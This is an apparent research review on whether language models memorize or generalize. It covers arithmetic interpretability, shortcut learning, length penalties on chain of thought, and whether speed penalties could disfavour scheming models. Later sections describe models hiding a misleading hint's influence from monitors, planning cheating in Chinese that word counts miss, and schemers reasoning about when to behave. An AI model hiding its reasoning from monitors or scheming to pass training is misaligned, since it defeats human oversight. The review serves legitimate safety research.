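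Most of these neurons follow a recognisable rule. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Another type of neuron responds when the first number is even. No single rule gives the answer, but every rule that fits 158 raises its score a little, so it ends up with the highest total. If one rule raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180 and another raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 get both increases.

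Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. The standard for a match was loose, since a neuron counted if it overlapped with the rule on more than 60% of the relevant problems. But removing the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. The model still solved many of the covered problems because other rules also supported the right answer.

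They also checked why the model makes mistakes. The problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching rules on average than those it got right, but those rules added slightly less to the score of the correct answer. Missing rules therefore don't seem to explain the errors, which can occur anywhere in the familiar range.

The rules built up gradually. Nikankin and colleagues examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different points in its training and found the same kind of mechanism from the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic onward. The small networks in the grokking experiments switched from one method to another, but Nikankin and colleagues saw no sign of this in Pythia. This fits Varma and colleagues' suggestion that language models may have no single moment when rules replace stored answers.

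### Circles and a line

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3.1-8B. They concluded instead that all three models use a single procedure to add. When tested on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, the models represent each number as a position along a line and on four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. To add two numbers, a model adds their angles on the circles, much as the small network did on the 113-hour clock.

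In 36 + 59, 36 lies at 6/10 of a turn on the circle that repeats every 10, and 59 lies at 9/10. These add up to 15/10, which is the same point as 5/10, so the answer ends in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, the angles add up to 95/100 of a turn. There, 94 and 95 are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise could turn one into the other, but on the circle that repeats every 10 they are 36 degrees apart. Only the line can separate 95 from 195, because all the circles repeat after 100.

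GPT-J adds two numbers in roughly the last two thirds of its layers. Layers 9 to 14 mostly copy the numbers to the position where the answer will appear, layers 14 to 18 build the representation of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

To test whether GPT-J uses this representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the internal signal for a number with a reconstruction made only from the line and circles. At the best layer, the reconstruction restored the correct answer's score 86% as much as the real signal did. A reconstruction of the same size made from powers of the number restored it 37% as much.

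Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the model performs the central step, the addition itself. They show that certain layers receive the representations of the two numbers and produce that of the sum, and they suspect that these layers use the same trigonometric identities as the small network. The line and circles also explained less about other tasks, and did worse than a general statistical summary of the signal for whole-number division and multiplication by 1.5.

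### A small table and a rough estimate

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models, computes the same sum. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features, which are units that each respond to a pattern in text, often one a person can recognise. They then followed how the features influence one another.

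They found two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer, with a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60" leading to one for "the sum is near 92". The other worked out the last digit, with a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" leading to one for "the sum ends in 5". Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The last-digit path is a lookup table with only 100 entries, one for each pair of digits. A table of every two-digit sum would need 10,000. The estimate can be rough because it only has to pick out the right number among those ending in 5, which are ten apart. If the paths combine this simply, an estimate of 89 would produce 85 instead of 95.

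The model also uses the addition table outside plain arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found the same last-digit feature active when the model predicted times in a table of astronomical measurements and when it predicted the year in a citation of the journal *Polymer*. *Polymer*'s first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1995 (36 + 1959). When the researchers swapped the feature for the one that adds 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

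When asked how it got 95, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The tracing shows no such steps. So a developer can't rely on a model's own description to tell whether it uses a general method.

The tracing method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes.

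### Memorization, an algorithm or something between?

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorization. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that language models trained on general text learn real mathematical algorithms. Lindsey and colleagues describe their two paths as heuristics, one of which relies on a memorized table.

The three studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions, and for addition they may largely be describing the same kind of mechanism. A neuron that responds to one part of the circle that repeats every 10 is most active for sums with certain last digits, so Nikankin and colleagues' method could classify it as a last-digit rule. A neuron that responds to the line or the largest circle could look like a rule for a range of results. Claude 3.5 Haiku's two paths also separate the last digit from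 the rough size.

The remaining disagreement is about whether a single procedure combines the pieces. Kantamneni and Tegmark have good evidence for how the models represent numbers, but not for how the models combine those numbers, and they accept that the rotation method could be one of several working together. Nikankin and colleagues could respond only to earlier work on circular representations, which they called a partial view because many other kinds of rule also contribute. They also studied four operations, while Kantamneni and Tegmark make their strongest claims about addition.

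Both older models seem to do something between storing answers and running a correct algorithm. They use far too few neurons to store the answers to all the different problems they solve. But GPT-J gets one in five two-digit sums wrong, which a correct algorithm wouldn't. Its representation of numbers also changes abruptly at 100, which suggests that it handles three-digit numbers separately. The earlier program for 8-bit multiplication also mixed stored answers with a procedure, but its procedure was exact.

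This may not be true of other models. Nikankin and colleagues note that models which read numbers one digit at a time might learn something closer to the schoolbook method. Kantamneni and Tegmark add that larger models may learn different algorithms, and today's leading models are far more capable than any of those studied.

A model's fixed number of layers also allows some step-by-step reasoning within a single pass, so the model isn't limited to looking up whole answers. Given a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku first represented Texas and then Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced its Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. It also used a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route, so training can produce both a chain of steps and a shortcut for the same question.

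### When nothing stored fits

A model built from stored answers and rules can fail when nothing it has stored fits the input, when it applies a rule where the rule doesn't hold, or when someone searches for inputs that defeat it. Most of the studies below measured only models' behavior, so they don't prove that stored rules caused the failures.

A lookup table returns nothing when it has no entry for an input, but a neural network always produces an output. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied what language models output when a problem is unlike their training data. They trained the models from scratch on an artificial task that involved transforming strings of letters, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. One operation moved every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR, and another moved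 the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem used two operations in a row, and the model wrote out the intermediate result before the final answer.

The models solved every problem that used a combination of operations from training. In one test, training included every combination except shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet twice. On that combination, the models got 0.01% of final answers right, although their intermediate results were always correct. According to Zhao and colleagues, the models fall back on the most similar combination they have seen. Given APPLE, a model would correctly write NCCYR, then move the N to the end and answer CCYRN. The right answer is APPLE, because two shifts of 13 places return each letter to where it started.

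This failure is easy to see if a test includes the missing combination, since accuracy drops from 100% to almost nothing. But it would go unnoticed if the test checked only the intermediate result, which is correct. In another test, models that had trained on the two different operations in one order had to apply them in the other. Every final answer was right because the order doesn't affect it, but every intermediate result was wrong.

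These models wrote out their steps, so having to answer at once can't explain the failure. The narrow training data is a more likely cause. The models quickly learned the new combinations when Zhao and colleagues trained them further with a 0.015% share of the missing data. Models from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters behaved similarly, and so did Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B after further training on the same task. But a task with a few operations is weak evidence of how often a model trained on a huge variety of text will meet a combination not covered by anything it has learned.

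### When a rule goes beyond its range

Models trained by Zhao and colleagues on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters. They tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. The models have a rule that works, but they apply it to inputs it doesn't cover.

*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) shows how training data can teach such a rule. The study covers tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. These tests often tell a story in which people move objects while others are out of the room, then ask, for example, where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are. Four of the eight datasets checked had serious shortcuts. In one of them, Hi-ToM, a model can get 95% of the answers right, and 99% on the most complicated questions, with the simple rule of giving the place where the object was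 when the first person named in the question left the scene.

Zhong and colleagues then trained models on another of the four, ExploreToM, and tested them on both datasets. They used three training methods. One taught the model to imitate correct answers, and the other two rewarded correct answers, with or without written reasoning first. Here are the percentages of correct answers for the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters:

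| Training on ExploreToM | ExploreToM | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 43.6 |
| Imitating correct answers | 95.8 | 34.2 |
| Rewards, with written reasoning | 94.3 | 35.3 |
| Rewards, without written reasoning | 96.1 | 34.0 |

All three methods raised the score on ExploreToM, the familiar dataset, by more than 30 points and lowered it on Hi-ToM by 8 to 10. Hi-ToM has its own shortcut, so it doesn't measure reasoning cleanly, which weakens this evidence. Still, whatever the models learned from ExploreToM did not carry over to Hi-ToM.

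Written reasoning didn't help on ExploreToM, but it did on data without obvious shortcuts. On OpenToM, one such dataset, the model trained with rewards and written reasoning scored 89.1%, against 83.1% for imitation and 78.7% for rewards without reasoning. Training also raised its score on a different dataset from 67.5% to 70.4%, while the score of the model trained by imitation fell to 56.8%. A developer who judged the methods on ExploreToM alone would conclude that written reasoning wastes tokens. A token penalty would further favor skipping the reasoning, though Zhong and colleagues did not use one.

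This kind of failure is harder to notice because scores on familiar data go up. Reading the model's reasoning can reveal it, but only if the model still writes that reasoning down. Zhong and colleagues report that models trained on data with shortcuts failed to give logically sound reasoning 90% of the time.

### Perfect orbits without gravity

A wrong or narrow rule can be even harder to notice if it gives the right answer on every new example of the training task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for solar systems it had never seen were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit).

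They then tested whether the model had learned Newton's law of gravity, which gives the force between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them. They trained it further to output the force on a planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system. It predicted the force at the other points poorly.

Vafa and colleagues also trained the model on forces from 10,000 solar systems, then used a program to search for the formula that best matched its predictions. They ran the search on five separate samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. Three of the formulas left out distance. When they ran the search on a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and speeds as inputs, they got the correct law every time.

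The five formulas are better evidence that the model had no consistent law of gravity than that it stored five, because a program that searches for formulas will find something that fits even inconsistent predictions. The model also didn't need a law of gravity for its original task. Kepler could predict orbits from their elliptical shape before Newton explained them, and training never required the model to predict a force. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up to the experiment, describes the reason for the failure as still unclear.

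Tests on games gave similar results. Vafa and colleagues trained models on the moves of the board game Othello, and the models' top predictions were legal moves about 90% of the time. After further training to reconstruct the board, the models often misplaced pieces but still got the set of legal next moves right, so they had kept roughly as much information about the board as the original training task required.

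The evidence about depth is mixed. Vafa and colleagues used a task like the earlier one with a row of nine squares, but with five squares. They measured how consistently a model treats different sequences of moves that end on the same square, where 1 is a perfect score. A transformer scored 0.48 and an LSTM scored 0.78, which fits the earlier finding that recurrent networks generalize better on such tasks. But on Othello, the transformer scored higher than the LSTM on the same measure.

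Vafa and colleagues discovered that the model lacked the law only by asking it for a different quantity. More tests on orbits would never have exposed the gap. A developer who doesn't know which new tasks a model will face can't easily choose the right test in advance.

### When an adversary searches for the gap

In these examples, researchers made the inputs unfamiliar by varying the data or the task. An adversary can instead search for inputs that make a model fail. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) did this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by training a program to beat the Go program KataGo. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

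The second program doesn't play Go well, but it beats KataGo by leading it into serious blunders. In its best-known strategy, the cyclic attack, it gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then captures the ring. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

KataGo chooses moves by looking ahead as well as by using a neural network, so it isn't limited to one pass through its layers. The attack plausibly works because the network learned to judge positions from games in which such rings rarely matter. If so, its learned rules failed on positions that training barely covered, but the attack alone doesn't prove this.

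This is the least visible of the failures. KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents doesn't reveal it, and random testing would be unlikely to find it. The rarity of such inputs protects a model only if nobody is choosing what to send it. For example, a random string would almost never be made up almost entirely of 1s, but an adversary could send one to the transformers that computed parity.

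Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo trained to resist their attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences: training on positions constructed by hand, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different network design. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all of them. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the cyclic attack, so the defended programs had learned to handle particular versions of it but not the general case.

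## What happens to reasoning models that are trained to think less?

The models in the arithmetic studies had to answer in one pass through their layers. Today's leading models usually write a chain of thought first, and every token of it takes time and money. Some developers therefore train models to write less with a length penalty, which is a speed penalty on the number of tokens in the chain of thought. This is the closest thing in regular use to the penalty that safety researchers have proposed. Developers use it to make models cheaper, not to prevent scheming, but their experiments show what a model loses when it is trained to think less.

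### How length enters the reward

Reasoning models improve through reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. In the basic version, a correct response scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, regardless of length.

The team behind the Kimi language models added a score that compares each response with the others to the same problem. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), who test three length penalties in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, give the rule as:

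length score = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

reward if correct = 1 + β × length score

reward if wrong = β × length score when that score is negative, and 0 otherwise

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model writes four correct responses of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens. Their length scores are 0.5, 0.25, 0 and −0.5, so if β is 0.2, their rewards are 1.1, 1.05, 1 and 0.9. A wrong response earns no bonus for being short.

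The rule can still favour a less reliable method. Suppose a careful method is always right but produces the longest response, while a shortcut produces the shortest response and is right 90% of the time. The careful method's reward is 1 − 0.5β and the shortcut's average reward is 0.9 × (1 + 0.5β), so the shortcut scores higher once β exceeds about 0.105. If the shortcut is right on every training problem, it scores higher at any β above zero.

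L1, another of the three methods, writes a target into the prompt, such as an instruction to think for 1,000 tokens. It then lowers the reward in proportion to how far the response falls over or under the target, so a user can still ask for more thinking after training. ThinkPrune cuts off every training response at a fixed number of tokens and grades what remains. A response that is cut off before it reaches the answer counts as wrong, but one that already fits earns no extra reward for being shorter. ThinkPrune therefore acts as a limit, like the cap on repetitions in the maze networks, whereas the Kimi rule always favours the shortest correct response in the group, even if all of them are short.

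### Writing the steps down instead of memorizing

A language model with too few layers for a general algorithm can write down each intermediate result and continue from there, as Liu and colleagues' transformer did. It then needs neither more layers nor a bigger table of stored answers. People who raise the objection to speed penalties usually consider two other outcomes, that the model learns a general algorithm or that it stores answers and narrow rules.

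*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves how much written steps help. Without them, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only what shallow circuits of AND and OR gates can solve. With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. For the parity of 1,000 bits, the earlier formula gave over three billion gates for a circuit of three levels. A deeper circuit needs about 3,000 gates, so that many written steps are enough. A model that writes down the running parity after each bit needs only 1,000 steps.

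*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a chain of thought adds little power if its length grows with the logarithm of the input length, but adds more on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the input length. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, prove that several algorithmic tasks require a minimum number of written steps. Their results apply to an idealized type of transformer, but they suggest that a length penalty can shorten some reasoning only so far before the model can no longer run the algorithm.

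He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested this on small transformers. One task amounts to tracking five cards through a long series of rearrangements, with 60 possible final orders. They prove that on long enough sequences, a model that answers after a fixed number of passes can do no better than guessing, which is right about 1.7% of the time. The proof depends on a standard but unproven conjecture about circuits, as does Liu and colleagues' five-card result.

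Models that wrote down the running order after every rearrangement solved sequences of every length tested, from 8 to 128. When He and colleagues erased the written steps before the final answer, accuracy fell to chance. Models trained without written steps did well only on sequences short enough to follow in one pass, and models with more layers could follow longer ones. He and colleagues also trained models to write fewer steps than there were rearrangements, but none of these shorter chains solved the task.

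They then erased the chains of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of competition maths problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing the chains. The models evidently need what their chains contain, though this test may exaggerate how much, because a model that has learned to read its answer off a chain may do worse without one than a model that has learned to answer directly.

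A length penalty therefore removes the alternative to memorization. When tokens are penalized, a model has to do more of the work in each pass. The network's design fixes how much sequential work a pass can do, so even aggressive length penalties don't change that capacity. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* measures this capacity and reports a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

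Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a network's depth as the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Without the size limit, every network would count as fairly shallow, however much sequential work it did, because a giant lookup table of every input and its output is a fairly shallow circuit that computes the same function.

Models are getting better at working in a single pass, but more slowly than they are improving with written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time it takes people, for models to succeed half the time without written reasoning. That length has been doubling roughly once a year. The evaluation organisation METR found that the comparable figure for software tasks with written reasoning doubled every 182 days. Redwood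 attributes most of the capability gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning. Some of its questions test factual recall, so part of the progress without written reasoning may come from better memory.

Written reasoning also helps models use what they have memorized. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on facts such as "dogs are a type of mammal" and "mammals are warm-blooded". Models that have stored both facts often fail to conclude that dogs are warm-blooded when they answer immediately. The researchers used reinforcement learning to teach the model to recall facts in writing and combine them. On questions like the one about dogs, it then did about as well as a model with all the facts in its prompt.

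The skill carried over to a second collection of facts that the model had memorized but never practised reasoning about. A rival method, which adds rewritten versions of the facts to the training data, made no measurable difference on facts that hadn't been rewritten. The model still struggled with strict reversals, such as naming a fictional celebrity from a description when it had learned to give the description from the name. With written reasoning, it could propose names and check each one, which got it well above chance but still far below a model given the facts in its prompt.

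Chaudhry and colleagues did not use a length penalty, but their result suggests a drawback of such penalties that the contrast between tables and algorithms leaves out. A model that stores facts can answer new questions if it has room to reason about them. If a penalty takes that room away, the model may be able to use those facts only to answer the questions it learned them from.

### How much can training cut?

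All this would matter less if most of the text in a chain of thought didn't help the model reach its answer. Several teams have shortened chains of thought considerably with little loss of accuracy.

*Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026) penalizes length only on problems the model has mastered. During training, the model tries each problem eight times. If any attempt fails, length doesn't affect the reward. If all eight succeed, responses up to the median length keep their full reward, longer ones lose some of it, and the longest loses all of it. With a median of 4,000 tokens and a longest response of 10,000, a response of 7,000 tokens would lose half its reward.

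Li and colleagues report responses 20 to 40% shorter at similar or better accuracy. In their main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model lost 0.3 points of accuracy on AIME when its responses were 18.8% shorter, and 2.7 points when they were 37.5% shorter. Further training for accuracy alone reversed such losses but also restored much of the length. A larger model's responses were 21% shorter before this recovery stage and 10% shorter after it. After a second round, they were only 3% shorter than at the start, and the model was over a point more accurate.

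They had trained the model to be brief only on maths, but it became briefer on everything. These are the results on other tests, from a version that had lost three points on AIME:

| Test | Subject | Change in score (points) | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Easier maths | −0.8 | −41.6% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | −0.4 | −34.8% |
| MMLU-Redux | General knowledge | +1.1 | −33.4% |
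| IFEval | Following instructions | +0.9 | −22.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | +3.7 | −31.8% |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | −1.3 | −22.1% |

The model's programming score rose because about 18% of its programs had previously run past the length limit and lost credit, and now they fit.

This is a weak test of generalization, and it does not test memorization. The subjects differ from the maths used for compression, but the model could already handle them, and it still wrote most of the reasoning it wrote before compression. To test for memorization, the team would have had to change the training problems, for instance by using different numbers, and check whether the compressed model did worse on the new versions. Li and colleagues see shorter reasoning as a sign that the model has internalized a skill, but a model that had memorized the answers would also write less, and these tests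 would not distinguish the two.

When Li and colleagues cut mastered responses off at the target length instead of lowering their reward, training became unstable, accuracy collapsed and the model filled its responses with meaningless repetition. ThinkPrune also cuts responses off, at a fixed limit, but it didn't cause these problems in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' experiments, so the problem may be how Li and colleagues applied the cut.

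Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation*, noticed that ordinary length rewards can discourage correct reasoning. Training compares each response with the average of its group. In the example with four correct responses, the average reward is about 1.01, so the 3,000-token response falls just below it and training makes that correct response less likely. Xu and colleagues instead give a small bonus to short correct responses and leave the long correct ones alone.

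Their models first learned to answer both with and without a chain of thought, then learned when to use each mode. The larger model skipped the chain of thought 77.6% of the time on MATH-500, but only about 10% of the time on the harder AIME problems.

After training the adaptive model on maths, they tested it on GPQA, whose multiple-choice science questions differ from the training problems in both subject and format. A model that always used a chain of thought got 47.5% right, and one that never did got 35.3%. The adaptive model got 50.4% with responses that were 51.0% shorter. This study tests generalization better than the other one does, though reinforcement learning probably accounts for much of the gain, since the same two-mode model scored 41.8% before that stage. The result is weak evidence about the effects of a real speed penalty, because the method never punishes long reasoning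 that ends in a correct answer.

It is also weak evidence about memorization. Even the model that never used the chain of thought wrote an average of 8,031 tokens per GPQA question, so it had plenty of room to work in the answer itself. Li and colleagues count the tokens of the whole response so that a model can't avoid the penalty by moving its reasoning into the final answer.

### Can reasoning be too long?

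In *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?*, Gan, Hao and Liu (2026) propose a theory in which some length pressure should improve generalization. They treat reasoning as a noisy walk towards the answer, where each written step brings the model closer but adds some randomness. Longer chains take smaller, more precise steps. They derive an upper limit on the expected error that is the sum of two terms. The first shrinks in proportion to 1/L, where L is the chain length, because short chains are too imprecise to reach the answer. The second grows roughly as √(L log L), because long chains follow the details of the particular prompt too closely. The limit is therefore lowest at an intermediate length.

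By this account, a chain of thought can be too short or too long, and the best length should rise with task difficulty and fall with the model's ability. Gan and colleagues trained models without a length penalty, and the lengths the models settled on followed both patterns. Five different training algorithms also led to similar lengths.

The experiments support the theory only indirectly. They show where length settles, not whether longer chains fail more often on unfamiliar problems. Large models might write less simply because they get more done in each pass. The length that minimizes the theory's upper limit on error also may not minimize the error itself. The theory treats the space of possible thoughts as continuous and uses definitions that Gan and colleagues describe as theoretical tools, not computable functions. "Overfitting" here means depending too much on the wording of one prompt,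 which is different from storing training answers.

If the theory is right, a length penalty could make a model less brittle on problems it overthinks, but it would make the model more brittle on problems that need longer reasoning, which are the ones it is least likely to have an answer for. Xu and colleagues' larger model may have benefited from this difference. Compared with a model that always used chain of thought, it wrote about 59% less on MATH-500 but only 41 to 43% less on the harder AIME problems.

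### What accuracy scores hide

Most researchers who shorten reasoning check only whether the model still gets its answers right. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, compared shortened models with their originals on other behaviours. They used HarmBench to measure how often a model refuses harmful requests and AgentHarm to measure how often it carries out harmful tasks with tools. For hallucination, they used FaithEval questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer, where the model should say so. They also tested general knowledge in 29 languages. Here are the percentages for several ways of shortening the reasoning of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B:

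| Version | Refuses harmful requests | Completes harmful tasks (lower is safer) | Correct across languages | Admits the text has no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8 | 55.5 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
| L1 | 58.8 | 61.7 | 68.2 | 79.0 |
| TokenSkip, which removes tokens | 65.3 | 54.3 | 60.3 | 75.0 |
| Instruction to be concise | 63.0 | 52.0 | 69.0 | 73.4 |
| Zeng and colleagues' own method | 65.0 | 55.4 | 65.6 | 75.0 |

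L1 made the model better at languages and at admitting ignorance, but also made it comply with about 40 more of the 400 harmful requests. On a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, L1 barely changed refusals but cut the share of unanswerable questions the model recognized from 51.0% to 34.6%. Thinkless, which trains a model to decide when to reason, caused a similar drop on another small model, from 53.2% to 36.4%.

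These tests show whether behaviour from earlier training survives a later stage that rewards something else. They do not measure memorization or generalization in the objection's sense. The small models' failures on FaithEval somewhat resemble those of Zhao and colleagues' models, which fell back on the most similar combination they knew when nothing stored fitted the problem. But a model may invent an answer for other reasons, and Zeng and colleagues did not look inside the models to find out why.

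Length alone doesn't explain the losses. The same method affected models differently, and a version that accounted for trustworthiness shortened reasoning by 19.3% with smaller losses. In another model, that version even raised refusals from 71.5% to 82.2%. A developer who measured only maths scores and token counts would have missed these differences.

### Can people still learn anything from shorter reasoning?

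The length of a model's reasoning also matters to people who read it to check on the model. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three open models on 2,223 competition maths problems, using Kimi's rule, ThinkPrune and L1 separately. They tested each L1 version with three token budgets in the prompt, for 15 combinations in all, and measured two things on quite different tasks.

One measure was faithfulness, or how much the reasoning helps someone predict the model's answers to related questions. Other models tried to predict these answers with and without the reasoning. If they were right 60% of the time without it and 70% with it, the reasoning added 10 of the 40 points available, for a score of 25%. Scores fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations. L1 shortened Olmo3-7B's reasoning by about 70%, and the model's score fell from 38.4% to around 21%. But Kimi's rule shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning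 by 65% and raised its score from 29.8% to 33.1%.

Most of the loss came from the models' answers becoming less consistent. On a task about diabetes, the original Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient whose glucose was at a diabetic level and no for 99% of the rest. After L1 training, and with a budget of 1,000 tokens in the prompt, it answered yes 91% of the time for the diabetic group, about half the time for the prediabetic group and a quarter of the time for patients with normal glucose. Its written reasoning still named glucose as the main factor, but a reader could no longer use that to predict its answers.

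The original model already relied on a narrow rule, and shorter reasoning made it follow that rule less reliably. This differs from the failure the objection predicts, since nothing in the result suggests that the model stored new answers. The result does show that length pressure on maths problems can disturb a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks, which is evidence of a different type of failure to generalize.

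The other measure was monitorability, or whether a monitor that reads only the reasoning can tell that something improper influenced the answer. In one test, the model learned a user's political views and might adjust its advice to suit them. Shorter reasoning was only slightly less monitorable, and no model scored more than 0.08 below its original on a scale where 1 is perfect. Even the shortest reasoning tended to begin by summarizing the user and their opinions.

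Heavy compression did more damage in the other test, where a medical question included a misleading hint, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a wrong answer. With the smallest L1 budget, all three models scored more than 0.2 lower, and Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Some chains stopped mentioning the hint and gave clinical reasons for the same answer. Others still mentioned it, but only as agreeing with a conclusion the model had supposedly reached on its own. The loss depended on how much training had shortened the chain relative to the original model's, and long chains could still be hard to monitor.

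Earlier researchers had reached conflicting conclusions. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, Kaufmann and colleagues predicted in 2026 that length penalties would make reasoning harder to monitor, and confirmed this on toy tasks by penalizing length above a fixed threshold. In 2025, MacDermott and colleagues had found no consistent effect from penalizing the number of words. However, some of their models learned to plan their cheating in Chinese. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a simple word count may have missed most of this reasoning.

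The newer results make the conflict less surprising, since the effect varied with the method, the model and the amount of compression. It probably also depends on how much text it takes to reveal the influence. A model can say in one sentence that it is considering a user's politics, and a mild length penalty leaves room for that. Reasoning about whether developers have set a trap may take much longer, and a model might leave it out to save tokens or do some of it within a single forward pass. Lewis-Lim and colleagues didn't test reasoning about traps, or models that act over many steps with tools.

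## Can the penalty be set so that it hurts scheming but not generalization?

Developers who use length penalties to save money can tune them by watching accuracy and token counts. Setting a speed penalty against scheming is harder, because it has to be strong enough that a schemer scores worse than an honest model, yet weak enough that a general method still beats a stored or narrow one. The formula from the multiplication example gives both limits.

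### A floor and a ceiling

Suppose an honest model and a schemer do a task equally well. The schemer takes r extra steps on each run to work out that it should behave, and its simpler goal saves s bits of description. With a penalty of w bits per step, the extra thinking adds w × r to the schemer's cost, and the simpler goal subtracts s. The honest model has the lower cost if w × r is greater than s, so the floor is w = s / r. The ceiling is the crossover above which the lookup table beats the general algorithm. The penalty does both jobs only if

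s / r < w < (table bits − algorithm bits) / (algorithm steps − table steps)

Take r = 10, Carlsmith's minimum for deciding to play along, and s = 1,000. The floor is then 100 bits per step. Here are the ceilings from the multiplication and sphere examples:

| Rival to the general method | Ceiling (bits per step) | Workable range |
|---|---|---|
| Table of 500 products | 83 | None |
| Table of 1,000 products | 172 | 100 to 172 |
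| Table of 10,000 products | 1,772 | 100 to 1,772 |
| Fixed list of neighbouring spheres | 0.9 | None |

These numbers are only an illustration, since no multiplication program could scheme. They also leave out the program built on products of 4-bit halves. Including it would raise the ceiling for 1,000 products to 725.

The sphere shortcut is the bigger problem. Developers need to keep the penalty below the crossover of every shortcut that the training data fails to expose, so the lowest crossover sets the ceiling. The floor would drop below 0.9 bits per step only if scheming took more than about 1,100 extra steps or saved fewer than ten bits.

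More varied data widens the range of workable penalties by raising the highest penalty that doesn't hurt generalization. It has no obvious effect on the lowest penalty that hurts scheming, which depends on the schemer's reasoning and its goal.

Nobody has measured r or s in a real model, the exchange rate between steps and bits in ordinary training, or the crossover for any realistic task. Carlsmith guesses that a schemer saves about 50 parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, that is 800 bits, which is close to the figure used here. If an honest model needed a million extra parameters, the amount he allows for a whole concept such as honesty, the floor would be 1.6 million bits per step.

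*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* uses chess programs as evidence about the exchange rate. A few years of improvements to the programs' rules for choosing moves are worth an exponential increase in computing power. This suggests that stored knowledge can replace a lot of computation, but it doesn't give a value for w. The post concedes that the two costs probably don't separate as neatly as the formula assumes, but it expects researchers to be able to measure how long a model takes to rederive a fact, using systems not far beyond those of 2022.

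### Raising the budget in small steps

The same post avoids choosing w by raising the model's computation budget in small steps until it does the task well. Extra steps within the budget carry no penalty, so training should find the simplest program that fits. The honest model should fit first, because a schemer has to do everything the honest model does and also work out why it should behave that way.

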